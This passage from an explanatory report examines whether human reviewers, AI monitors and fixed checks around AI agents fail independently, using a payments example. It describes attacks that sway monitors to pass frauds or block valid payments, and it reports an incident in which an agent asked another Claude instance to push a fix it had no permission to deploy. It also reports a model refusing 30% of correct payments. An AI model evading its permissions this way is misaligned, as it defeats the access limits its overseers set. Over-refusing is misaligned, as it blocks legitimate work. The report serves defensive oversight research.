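People's catch rate varies just as much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as answering mail and booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

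That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and the setting probably explains most of the difference. There were 18 prompts rather than dozens or hundreds, they described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them should have been refused. A reviewer who finds something wrong every few prompts has a reason to keep looking. The two studies also count different things as failures. Some participants may have been happy to get the $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for, but probably no tester wanted a destructive command to run.

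In a second group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the person, including all seven that overstepped. People then approved those seven 46% of the time. At the payments company, any one safeguard can hold a payment, so H can only add to M's catches. If H could instead release payments that M holds, H could also undo M's catches. But blocking everything the model flagged in Yan's study would have stopped three of the eleven actions that the task required.

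A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who approved everything, but they approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about. Their own rules determined which prompts they saw, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to closer reading.

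### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees a machine's verdict may trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads people to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to act on advice that is wrong. At the payments company, H might see that M gave a forged invoice a suspicion score of 0.1 and pass it without opening the attachment.

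The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment that the report cites, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave online crowd workers tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks like those in their own jobs. The survey suggests that the crowd workers had no incentive to check. The same may be true of Anthropic's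 paid testers, who had programming skills but no stake in the outcome.

### Can better design rescue review?

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks reviewers inevitably get worse at their job when they have to approve things repeatedly. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he told The Register that reviewers start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them with emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones, even though lives are at stake.

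Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record who it acted for. If an agent's script takes a system down, whoever deployed the agent is responsible for the damage. Amazon also has fixed rules against destructive actions and caps each agent's permissions.

The reasoning is sound for a stream of near-identical prompts, and Anthropic's figures fit it. But holding someone responsible after an outage doesn't prevent it. It may make people deploy agents more carefully, though that protection is slower and less certain than a check before the action. His nurse example also suggests a different remedy, since a hospital with too many false alarms would do better to reduce them than to stop sending nurses.

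Amazon hasn't abandoned human approval either. Guidance from AWS, its cloud division, still explains how to pause an agent's workflow until a reviewer decides. In March 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a series of failures of the company's retail website. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon responded by adding reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, although the company said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. This is compatible with Brandwine's view, because a senior engineer who studies a few risky changes is doing a different job from a developer who clicks through a hundred prompts.

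The case for keeping review therefore depends on giving reviewers a job they can do, starting with a manageable workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention runs down with each request and finds that sending every action to that person can be less safe than sending fewer. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) studies developers who use coding agents and hypothesizes, but does not show, that they review less closely as requests pile up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

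Suppose H stops checking all one million payments and checks only the 30,000 that exceed €50,000 or go to a recently changed account, and that these include 300 of the 1,000 wrong payments. If H catches 60% of those 300, H finds 180 wrong payments in 500 hours. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, checking every payment would find 136 in 16,700 hours. These figures are all illustrative, especially the 60%. The choice of which payments to check also doesn't depend on M's score.

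Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a report can fall under both). A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The equivalent at the payments company is a prompt that shows a supplier's name and an amount without the invoice.

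Time and effort matter in much the same way. If H has one minute per payment but needs four to compare the invoice with the purchase order, H can't do the comparison, however diligent they are. Rejecting should also take no more work than approving, because extra effort can sharply discourage corrections. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written justification, H has an incentive to approve.

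*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of people suited to review: experts in the subject and people trained to detect AI failures. A clerk who has dealt with the paper merchant for years will notice an odd order that a general reviewer would accept. That expertise helps only if the reviewer has the authority to refuse. A payment should stay on hold until H decides, as in the AWS arrangement. If it goes out automatically after an hour, or a manager routinely overrules H to keep suppliers happy, H doesn't really have that authority.

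The order in which H sees the invoice and M's score affects independence most directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which an algorithm's score failed to make people's decisions more accurate because they anchored on the number. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) discusses cognitive forcing, in which designers try to counter this with interface features that make people think before they accept a machine's recommendation. One version asks for the person's own judgment first, so H would record a verdict on the invoice before seeing M's score. This takes longer, but if H sees the score first, a low score will reassure H about the payments that M has missed.

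Review can also happen earlier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, and that tools make mistakes easy to undo so that people don't have to catch them all beforehand. The 39% rejection rate for plans is some reason to expect people to take that confirmation seriously. An agent can still depart from an approved plan, so risky actions need their own check.

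A company that makes any of these changes has to check whether the change worked. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing all need direct evaluation. The payments company could use Anthropic's method and plant wrong payments in H's queue, with a block that prevents any money from moving. With 100 planted payments and a true catch rate of 60%, the measured rate would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true one. If M judges the same payments, the company can fill in its own version of the table above. The planted payments have to be as hard to spot as real wrong payments, or the test will overstate H's catch rate.

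## Which safeguards count as independent of one another?

Chemical engineers have to decide how many of a plant's alarms, valves and operators they may count as separate protection. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can stop an accident whatever started it and whatever the other layers do. In practice engineers often use four tests. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies them to an alarm on a pressurised vessel, where a controller should close a valve if the liquid gets too low:

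- The alarm is specific, because it measures the liquid level, and a low level is the danger.
- It is independent, because it has its own connections and hardware and still works if the controller fails.
- It is dependable, since it is available at least 90% of the time.
- It is auditable, because staff can inspect it routinely.

The payments company could apply the same tests to R. R passes all four when the account number belongs to a fraudster. It fails the first when the amount was misread, because it has no rule about amounts. If the fraud began when somebody changed the supplier's details in the vendor record, R fails the second, because that change also disabled the check. Whether R is independent of M therefore depends on the kind of wrong payment the company has in mind.

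According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014), engineers normally settle effectiveness and independence during the analysis but often ignore the fourth test, auditability, until someone has to do the audit.

Safeguards that are documented as independent may also not be. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded, and British regulators later asked similar sites to analyse their protection against overfilling. Chambers and Pearson (2011) reviewed problems in those analyses in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*. They warn that a high-level alarm should not count as a safeguard if the accident starts with the failure of the gauge that drives it. Two alarms are not independent if the same overworked operator has to respond to both, or if both rely on one valve to stop the flow.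 The regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, asked for overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge in its draft standard *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks*.

### Separate teams with the same model

Software engineers have traditionally judged independence by who does the checking. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, specifies three kinds. Technical independence means the checkers form their own view of a system they did not build. Managerial independence means they report to different managers, and financial independence means the developers don't control the checkers' budget. NASA uses almost the same list for its outside verifiers. A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle software called independence the most misunderstood feature of such verification and described it as freedom to work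 without interference.

That freedom matters when a manager with a deadline wants a checker to pass something. It does much less to prevent two honest people from making the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Another reason to use outside verifiers, according to NASA's handbook, is that new tools and perspectives turn up problems that excellent engineers have overlooked. But that benefit depends on the verifiers thinking differently, and a separate team may not.

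Ghanem argues that separate teams can still miss the same errors when both use the same model. Suppose the payments company hires an outside firm to check its payments. The firm has its own managers and budget, but it runs its checks with the same model that powers M. A forged invoice that gets past M will probably get past the firm too. Sharing a model violates the spirit of technical independence, but an auditor who looks at staff lists and reporting lines won't find the violation.

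### Eight possible links

Ghanem lists six things that two safeguards can share. For safeguards around an agent, it makes sense to add access and the evidence source, which is the separate record a safeguard checks an action against.

| Link | Illustration at the payments company | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two monitors learned what a normal invoice looks like from the same public documents | Ask the vendors what data their models have in common |
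| Model family | M and a second monitor descend from one base model | Give both the same known wrong payments and compare their misses |
| Training procedure | One vendor trained both monitors to be lenient about the same irregularities | Compare verdicts across vendors, with the origin of each output hidden |
| Tools and context | H and M both see the text that one scanning program extracted | Inspect the configuration and plant harmless test errors in it |
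| Method of checking | Two monitors judge plausibility and neither compares digits | List the kinds of error that each method can detect |
| Standard checked against | H and M apply the same mistaken discount policy | Have the person responsible for the policy review it |
| Evidence source | H and M both read the supplier's invoice | Trace each record back to whoever can change it |
| Access | One administrator can raise M's threshold and edit the vendor record | List every account and agent that can alter or bypass each safeguard |

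Each of these links can be partial. Buying the second monitor from another vendor removes the link through training procedure but only part of the link through model family, because the vendors have probably trained on much of the same public text. It doesn't affect the links in the last five rows. Ghanem's list is an analysis, not a measurement, so it doesn't show which links matter most. An experiment from October 2026 gives a fairly clear answer for payments.

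### Which payment monitors failed together

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, built twelve monitors by pairing each of four small models made by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google with each of three sources: the invoice e-mail, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal. Each monitor checked invented payments using only its one source, the user's request, the proposed payment and a note from the paying agent. Zanolini attacked the monitors to get fraudulent payments approved and correct ones blocked, and recorded which monitors gave wrong verdicts on the same payment.

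Before collecting any data for the main study, he pre-registered his hypotheses and criteria for success. An earlier pilot had failed its main test. It had put both kinds of mistake into one list of joint failures, and no approval rule could work on that list. The pilot data suggested that the two kinds follow different patterns, so he tested this on 6,560 new items, nearly all payments under attack.

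Monitors approved frauds together when they read the same record. Whenever an attack reliably led a group of monitors to approve fraud, all the monitors in that group read the same record, regardless of which company made their models. In about one in a thousand of the 3,120 fraud attempts, a monitor outside such a group wrongly approved the fraud.

Wrongly blocked payments followed a different pattern. The largest groups contained eight to ten of the twelve monitors and spanned all three sources. All twelve monitors read the agent's note, and those in these groups tended to be swayed by it. Susceptibility differed greatly between models. All 38 attacks aimed at one or two model families made the Mistral monitors reject at least half of the correct payments involved, but none did this to the Google monitors. When Zanolini hid the note, false rejections fell almost to their level without attacks.

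Part of the approval result was inevitable, because only monitors that read the invoice can see that an attacker has altered it. The informative result is that almost no other attack worked. The agent's note reached all twelve monitors and could have led every monitor in a model family to approve a fraud, but it didn't. Sharing a source predicted joint failure well (a rank correlation of about 0.70), while sharing a model family hardly predicted it at all (0.01).

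Model family may still matter in other settings. These were deliberate attacks on fields that a monitor can compare, such as an account number, and Zanolini says his choice of prompt plausibly helped keep the approval side so tidy. Ordinary mistakes on hard cases may depend much more on what models learned in training, and language models tend to make the same errors as one another.

### Counting approvals by source

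The two patterns explain why counting votes is a poor idea. A forged invoice can get approval from all four monitors that read it, so a safe vote needs at least five approvals. But during some attacks in the pilot, only two to four monitors would approve a correct payment, so a five-vote rule would block it.

Zanolini instead proposes paying when the monitors that approve have read at least two different sources between them. If four monitors approve but all read only the same forged invoice, they count as one source and the payment fails. If one monitor that read the invoice and another that read the vendor record both approve, the payment passes even if the other ten monitors object.

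In the main study, the source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to more accurate monitors, blocked 7.4%, and a simple majority blocked 57%. The source rule and the weighted vote approved frauds equally rarely, about once in a thousand. Most of the correct payments in the test were under attack, so these are not everyday false-alarm rates. The source rule's advantage remained when Zanolini divided the attacks differently. It shrank when he tested on attacks aimed at a model family that the rules had not been tuned on, and in three of those four tests it fell below five percentage points, the minimum he had set in advance as worthwhile.

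At the payments company, H and M read the same invoice and purchase order, so H's approval adds a vote but no new source. R's approval adds the vendor record. The company would therefore keep all its sources if it dismissed H but lose one if it switched off R, even though R is a much cruder safeguard. The count of sources can differ by type of error, though. R's approval adds nothing when an amount is misread, so without H only M is left to catch that error.

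The sources also have to be separate. If the portal and the vendor record both draw on one upstream feed, they count as one source. Chambers and Pearson found a similar problem in reliability data, where the same figure appears in several databases and looks like corroboration.

### The test that failed, and what a rule engine restored

Zanolini had also predicted that no attack would leave all the remaining approvers on a single source. That prediction failed. One attack got ten of the twelve monitors to reject correct payments at least half the time, and the two that held out both read the invoice. The two-source rule then blocks a correct payment. Relaxing the rule so that two invoice readers are enough doesn't help, because a forged invoice could win over the same two. No rule for combining these twelve verdicts can get both cases right, and Zanolini reports a negative result, as he had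 committed himself to do. (The attack was aimed at a single model family. Six attacks that he had built specifically to break the prediction did not break it.)

He then added a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record and ignores all prose. Like R, it is a fixed check. Under the attack that had broken the original pool, the approvers were now the two invoice readers and the rule engine, which together cover two sources. The two-source rule could now handle every attack that had reliably misled a group of monitors, and it blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. The rule engine would have helped much less in a vote, because a majority of misled models could outvote it.

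A forged vendor record still misleads the rule engine. Zanolini calculates that defending against an attacker who can forge one record and sway every model at once requires three fixed checks on three separate records. He concedes that these checks would make the models unnecessary for this task. Companies need models when the evidence is an e-mail or web page that somebody has to read, or when the question is whether a payment that matches every record is a duplicate.

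Zanolini also tested larger models, without pre-registration: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek was easy to talk into blocking correct payments, but such attempts almost never worked on the others. Frauds still got through by way of a source, and only past the models that read that source. He had developed most of these attacks against the small models, so the larger ones faced an easier test than a determined fraudster would give them.

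Opus 5.5 had a different problem, refusing 30% of correct payments when the evidence looked tampered with. This matters for a company that pays only when every safeguard approves. Zanolini gives the example of a fixed check and two models that each independently refuse 30% of correct payments. Requiring all three to approve lets 49% of correct payments through, while requiring only two lets 91% through.

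All of this comes from one researcher and one synthetic task with three separate records. Many actions have only one source of truth, and some have no record to compare. The rule also can't catch a payment that matches every record but that nobody should have requested.

### Common pairs

Companies often run several copies of a model, each told to look for something different. The copies all have the same training, so they will tend to find the same flaws hard to see. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes such a system for reviewing code in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, and writes that narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots". He gives no measurement of this, and it is hard to believe as stated. Separate prompts may well help each agent concentrate, and an agent that has read something misleading doesn't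 automatically pass it on to the others. Clinton also reports that the automated reviews now in place would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful catch rate, but it isn't evidence about whether the agents miss different things.

Giving two copies of a model different prompts helps more if the copies also see different evidence. In Zanolini's study, copies of one small model that read different records did not approve frauds together, while four different models that read the same record did. The payments company would probably gain more by giving a second copy of M access to the supplier's portal than by telling it to be more suspicious of the invoice.

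**Models from two vendors.** On a sample of 1,020 verdicts each, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed every time. Each was wrong exactly when the record it read contained false details, so using three vendors gave no protection against a forged record. It may still help against other failures, since DeepSeek and the closed models differed so much in how easily they could be swayed. Ghanem recommends using different models to build and check software, but regards the vendor's name as weak evidence of independence and wants companies to measure it. That seems right, so a company that adds a second vendor still has reason to test whether the models fail independently.

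**A model and a person who sees its verdict first.** Reviewers tend to anchor on a score, so this pair can lose its initial independence if the screen shows the model's verdict before the person decides. Ghanem hypothesizes that the person will then miss more of the same cases the model misses. A company could test this by showing the score early to half of its reviewers and late to the rest.

Someone who has already formed a view may disregard evidence against it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the 1989 crash of a Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, which killed 47 people. The left engine failed and smoke filled the cabin. In the earlier versions of the aircraft that the pilots knew, smoke indicated a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down. They did this even though several instruments showed that the left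 engine had failed. Similarly, H could disregard a contradictory purchase order after seeing a low score from M.

**A model and a fixed check** are usually the strongest of these pairs. A program that compares account digits has no training data and doesn't judge whether an invoice looks normal, so whatever leads M to miss a payment shouldn't lead the program to miss it too. According to Ghanem, the weakness of such checks is their coverage. They find only what their authors wrote rules for.

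The pair can still fail together if the fixed check gets its input from a model. Suppose the company adds a rule that the payment must not exceed the invoice total, but takes the total from the field the agent filled in when it read the invoice. If the agent misreads €4,810 as €8,410, the field and the payment both contain €8,410, and the rule passes the payment. To catch such errors, the rule has to get the total from a source the agent didn't fill in.

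**Code and tests by the same model.** The company asks a model to write a program that deducts early-payment discounts, along with tests for it. The contract allows 2% off for payment within ten days. The supplier means calendar days, but the model assumes working days in both the program and the tests. Every test passes, and the company takes discounts it isn't entitled to. The tests can catch slips, such as a deduction of 20% instead of 2%, but they can't catch this error because they rely on the same misreading. Even if the model writes the tests in a fresh session without seeing the code, it may well read "ten days" the same way. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment in which the joint failures of coding agents clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous. The company can fix this by having someone who knows the contract supply a few worked examples with the right answers.

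### Guards that don't rely on learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby would go further and base the whole case for a system's safety on conventional components. They argue that engineers should trust a trained model as little as possible, because nobody can understand its inner workings well enough to guarantee its behaviour. Engineers should instead surround it with simpler systems that they can verify and that, if good enough, keep the whole system safe largely regardless of how the model fails.

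They accept that different learned components are usually more reliable together than alone. But where failures must be extremely rare, they see no feasible way to establish that the components fail independently, because doing so would take an enormous number of tests. They say it is possible to gain modest confidence in independence, or to find signs that two systems are not independent.

A guard can also fail because it relies on the same faulty input as the system it checks. In a self-driving car, one model turns camera images into a map of nearby objects, and the driving software plans from that map. Suppose engineers add a guard that applies fixed, fully verified rules about safe distances to the same map. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard will miss the pedestrian too. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can't rely on such a guard even if they have verified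 it. Giving the guard its own sensors helps, but if it needs another trained model to interpret their data, the two models might still fail together.

Safeguards without learned components tend to be crude. For example, an emergency brake that reacts to any obstacle will sometimes stop for a cardboard box. One proposed solution comes from nuclear power stations, which have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that steps in when the plant drifts out of its safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a very high standard. The case for safety depends on the shutdown system, and the limitation system keeps shutdowns rare because they are expensive.

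The payments company could divide the work in a similar way. M would catch most wrong payments, and a fixed daily limit on the account would cap the loss when M fails. The company then doesn't need a precise estimate of how independent M is, provided it can afford to lose the daily limit. This works because the loss is an amount of money, which a fixed rule can limit. It is much harder to write a fixed rule that limits the damage from a misleading message to a customer.

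### A mixed case: the auto mode classifier

The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code is only partly independent of the agent it judges. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described its design. The agent is also a Claude model, so the two share a developer and presumably much of their training.

Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's arguments therefore can't lead the classifier to approve an action, and a misleading web page can affect the classifier only by changing what the agent does. Shared text of this kind caused the wrongly blocked payments in Zanolini's study. The user's messages also give the classifier information that the agent didn't write.

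The restriction seems to have made the classifier better as well as more independent. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped the user's wishes. The classifier had its lowest miss rate when it was shown the actions alone, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up, and it has no record of its own showing whose job it is. This is roughly what one would expect from a design that separates the safeguard's inputs from the agent's without giving the safeguard any new evidence about the world.

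A second component, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans the material that the classifier never sees and warns the agent about suspicious content. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one alone. This is plausible because their inputs differ, but the post gives no figure for how often both fail. The classifier's own two stages use the same input and the same instructions except for the last one, so a company should count them as one safeguard.

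### Access

Clinton describes a failure that had nothing to do with anyone's judgment, involving an Anthropic agent that investigates incidents. The agent could write documents, post in company chat channels and read the logs of live systems, but it had no permission to deploy a fix. After an upgrade of the underlying model, it contacted another Claude instance over Slack, without being told to, and asked it to push the fix, because that instance could write code. A required human approval step caught the attempt.

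The company meant to separate the agent that diagnosed problems from the agent that could change code, but the separation held only until the first agent asked the second for help. Clinton recommends drawing the boundary around access and actions, including access to other agents, because instructions and beliefs about what a model can do are not a boundary. The human approval worked because it applied to the change, whichever agent proposed it. This is a single incident that Anthropic chose to describe, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

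The payments company could have the same weakness. Suppose its agent can't edit the vendor record but can exchange messages with an assistant that can. The agent asks the assistant to "correct" an account number, then proposes a payment to that account. R compares the payment with the altered record and finds a match, so it is no longer a separate check, even though its code hasn't changed.

People's credentials can create the same link. If one administrator account can raise M's threshold and edit the vendor record, then whoever steals its password can disable both M and R. Comparing their past misses would not reveal this risk, because the theft has not happened yet. AIChE's criteria for a protection layer include access security and management of change for similar reasons. The company has to work out who can alter or bypass each safeguard, including indirectly through other agents, and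 check again when it upgrades a model or gives an agent a new tool.

### People share blind spots too

People also learn from the same textbooks and copy one another's habits. If shared training is a reason to doubt that two models are independent, it seems inconsistent to treat a human reviewer as independent by default.

Ghanem replies that the relevant comparison is between the reviewer and the agent, not between two reviewers. Two reviewers may well miss the same things, but when a person checks a payment that an agent proposes, the overlap that matters is between the person's misses and the agent's mistakes. He argues that people and models make mistakes in different ways, citing manipulated images that reliably fool trained classifiers but affect human observers only under severe time pressure, and then much less.

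That is a reason to expect less overlap, but it doesn't show how much less. Images also differ greatly from invoices, which forgers design to deceive people. In Anthropic's test of command approval, the human testers stopped fewer of the commands the classifier missed than they would have if their errors were independent of the classifier's. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people and AI systems form such different pictures of a situation that each may be a poor judge of the other.

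Ghanem accepts most of this and wants companies to test a person and a model as they would any other pair of safeguards. The eight links also apply to people, and some are easier to change than how a person thinks. For example, instead of rereading the same invoice, H can phone the supplier on a number from the original contract, which gives H a source that neither M nor the forger controls.

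## Why do learned safeguards fail on the same cases?

Two monitors from different vendors can pass the same forged invoice even though they share no code, servers or staff. Usually their training had something in common, possibly without either vendor knowing.

### From training to a joint miss

Developers train language models largely on public text, and much of that text overlaps between developers. Suppose the shared text contains many ordinary invoices but hardly any in which a fraudster has kept a supplier's real letterhead and changed only the account number. Monitors from two vendors may both learn that a familiar letterhead goes with a legitimate invoice. Both would then give the fraud a low suspicion score, even though neither vendor copied the other.

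The overlap grows if both monitors are built from the same base model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks with a smaller amount of further training. That training teaches each monitor about payments but probably leaves in place any of the base model's mistakes that nobody thought to correct.

Some developers also train a model on another model's outputs, which is cheaper than paying people to label examples. Suppose a large model labels 100,000 invoices and wrongly marks every invoice with a made-up tax number as valid. A monitor trained on those labels would learn to accept such invoices too, because its training data doesn't distinguish the wrong labels from the correct ones. If two unrelated vendors bought the labels to train their monitors, both monitors would make the same error.

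Safety training can have a similar effect. Developers reward models for being helpful and for refusing harmful requests, often with similar methods and similar ideas of a good answer. If two vendors each penalise their monitor for obstructing users, both monitors may let borderline payments through. Methods that seem different can also work alike. Unlearning, for example, tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse, but research cited in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that it works in much the same way.

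A monitor that gives higher ratings to answers in its own style is not independent of an agent that writes in that style. If the agent justifies a payment with the same phrases and order of argument the monitor would have used, the monitor may rate the justification as more convincing than it is.

### No diagram shows these links

An engineer can check a drawing to see whether two pumps depend on the same power cable, but no comparable record shows what two models share. Developers seldom publish a full list of their training texts, and they may not know how many of the web pages they collected were written by other models. The weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't help much either, because no single number represents "accepts a familiar letterhead" and two models can make the same mistake with entirely different numbers. If a vendor does name the base model, the company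 learns that a link exists but not which payments it affects.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that connects the two models. They also tried to predict how similar any two models' errors would be from the information they had, such as the company, the accuracy and, for open models, the architecture and size. This explained between a third and three fifths of the variation, so the usual descriptions of models miss much of what makes two of them err alike.

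### How alike are the mistakes?

Kim and colleagues used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched. On the larger leaderboard they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the smaller one they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Nearly every pair matched more often than the random rate. On the larger leaderboard, the match rate was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about seven points higher for models with the same architecture.

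These percentages are not joint miss rates, so the payments company can't use them to calculate how many frauds get past two monitors. A monitor can be wrong about a fraud only by passing it, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. The results are still some evidence that monitors share blind spots.

A simulation in the same paper comes closer. Each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those rejected were presumably a poor match for the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap, but using different models clearly didn't give applicants twenty independent chances.

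Goel and colleagues built a measure that allows for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two monitors each judge 90% of test payments correctly (an illustrative figure) and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of payments and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, also uses the probabilities a model gives to each answer, so a 51–49 verdict and a 49–51 verdict count as almost the same.

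They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that the result wouldn't merely reflect a company training new models from its old ones. Similarity rose with accuracy on two large sets of questions. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

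This matters for monitors because a judge tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the link remained after the researchers corrected for the graded model's accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Meta model's, although the Meta model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

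Neither result proves that similarity causes the higher marks. Goel and colleagues point out that showing this would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, and how to do that is an open problem. Their measure of similarity also comes from questions with fixed options.

Another source of doubt is that wrong answer keys could account for part of the rise in shared mistakes among more accurate models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports errors in the key of MMLU-Pro, one of the two question sets that Goel and colleagues used. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake, and this would happen more often with better models.

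### What later studies add

Comparing models with random guessers also somewhat exaggerates shared failure, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from the answers of models outside the pair being compared. Across 38 recent models and ten benchmarks, shared failure remained above chance on average, with a mean score of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

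They also looked for a way to identify less similar models in advance. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the texts, as in a zip file. Texts from two models have patterns in common if they compress much better together than separately. The pairs of models with the fewest common patterns had about half as much shared failure as the pairs with the most (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity in the answers' meaning made almost no difference by itself, so the payments company can't conclude much from two monitors giving different-sounding reasons. The compression measure is only a weak predictor, though. Its relationship with shared failure went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was statistically clear on only four.

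Results for particular pairs of models vary widely. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and those of Claude and Gemini alone had a correlation of 0.74. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 other tasks, and an average of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. With so few tasks, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily produce 0.12. Still, the contrast suggests that whether two vendors' models fail together depends heavily on the task and version, so a company can't use a correlation measured on forecasts to judge this for payments.

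### Coding agents repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment

The independently written missile-interceptor programs of 1986 failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program. They then ran the 48 programs that passed the original experiment's 200-case screening test on a million random inputs.

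More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But on 429 inputs at least two programs failed together, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the one in 1986, but one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, lowers it. The published counts imply that chance overlaps between that program and the others make up roughly three quarters of the 115. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times as common as independence predicts.

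Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is far bigger than it needs to be, so the program wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Agents from several vendors made this mistake in all three languages. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

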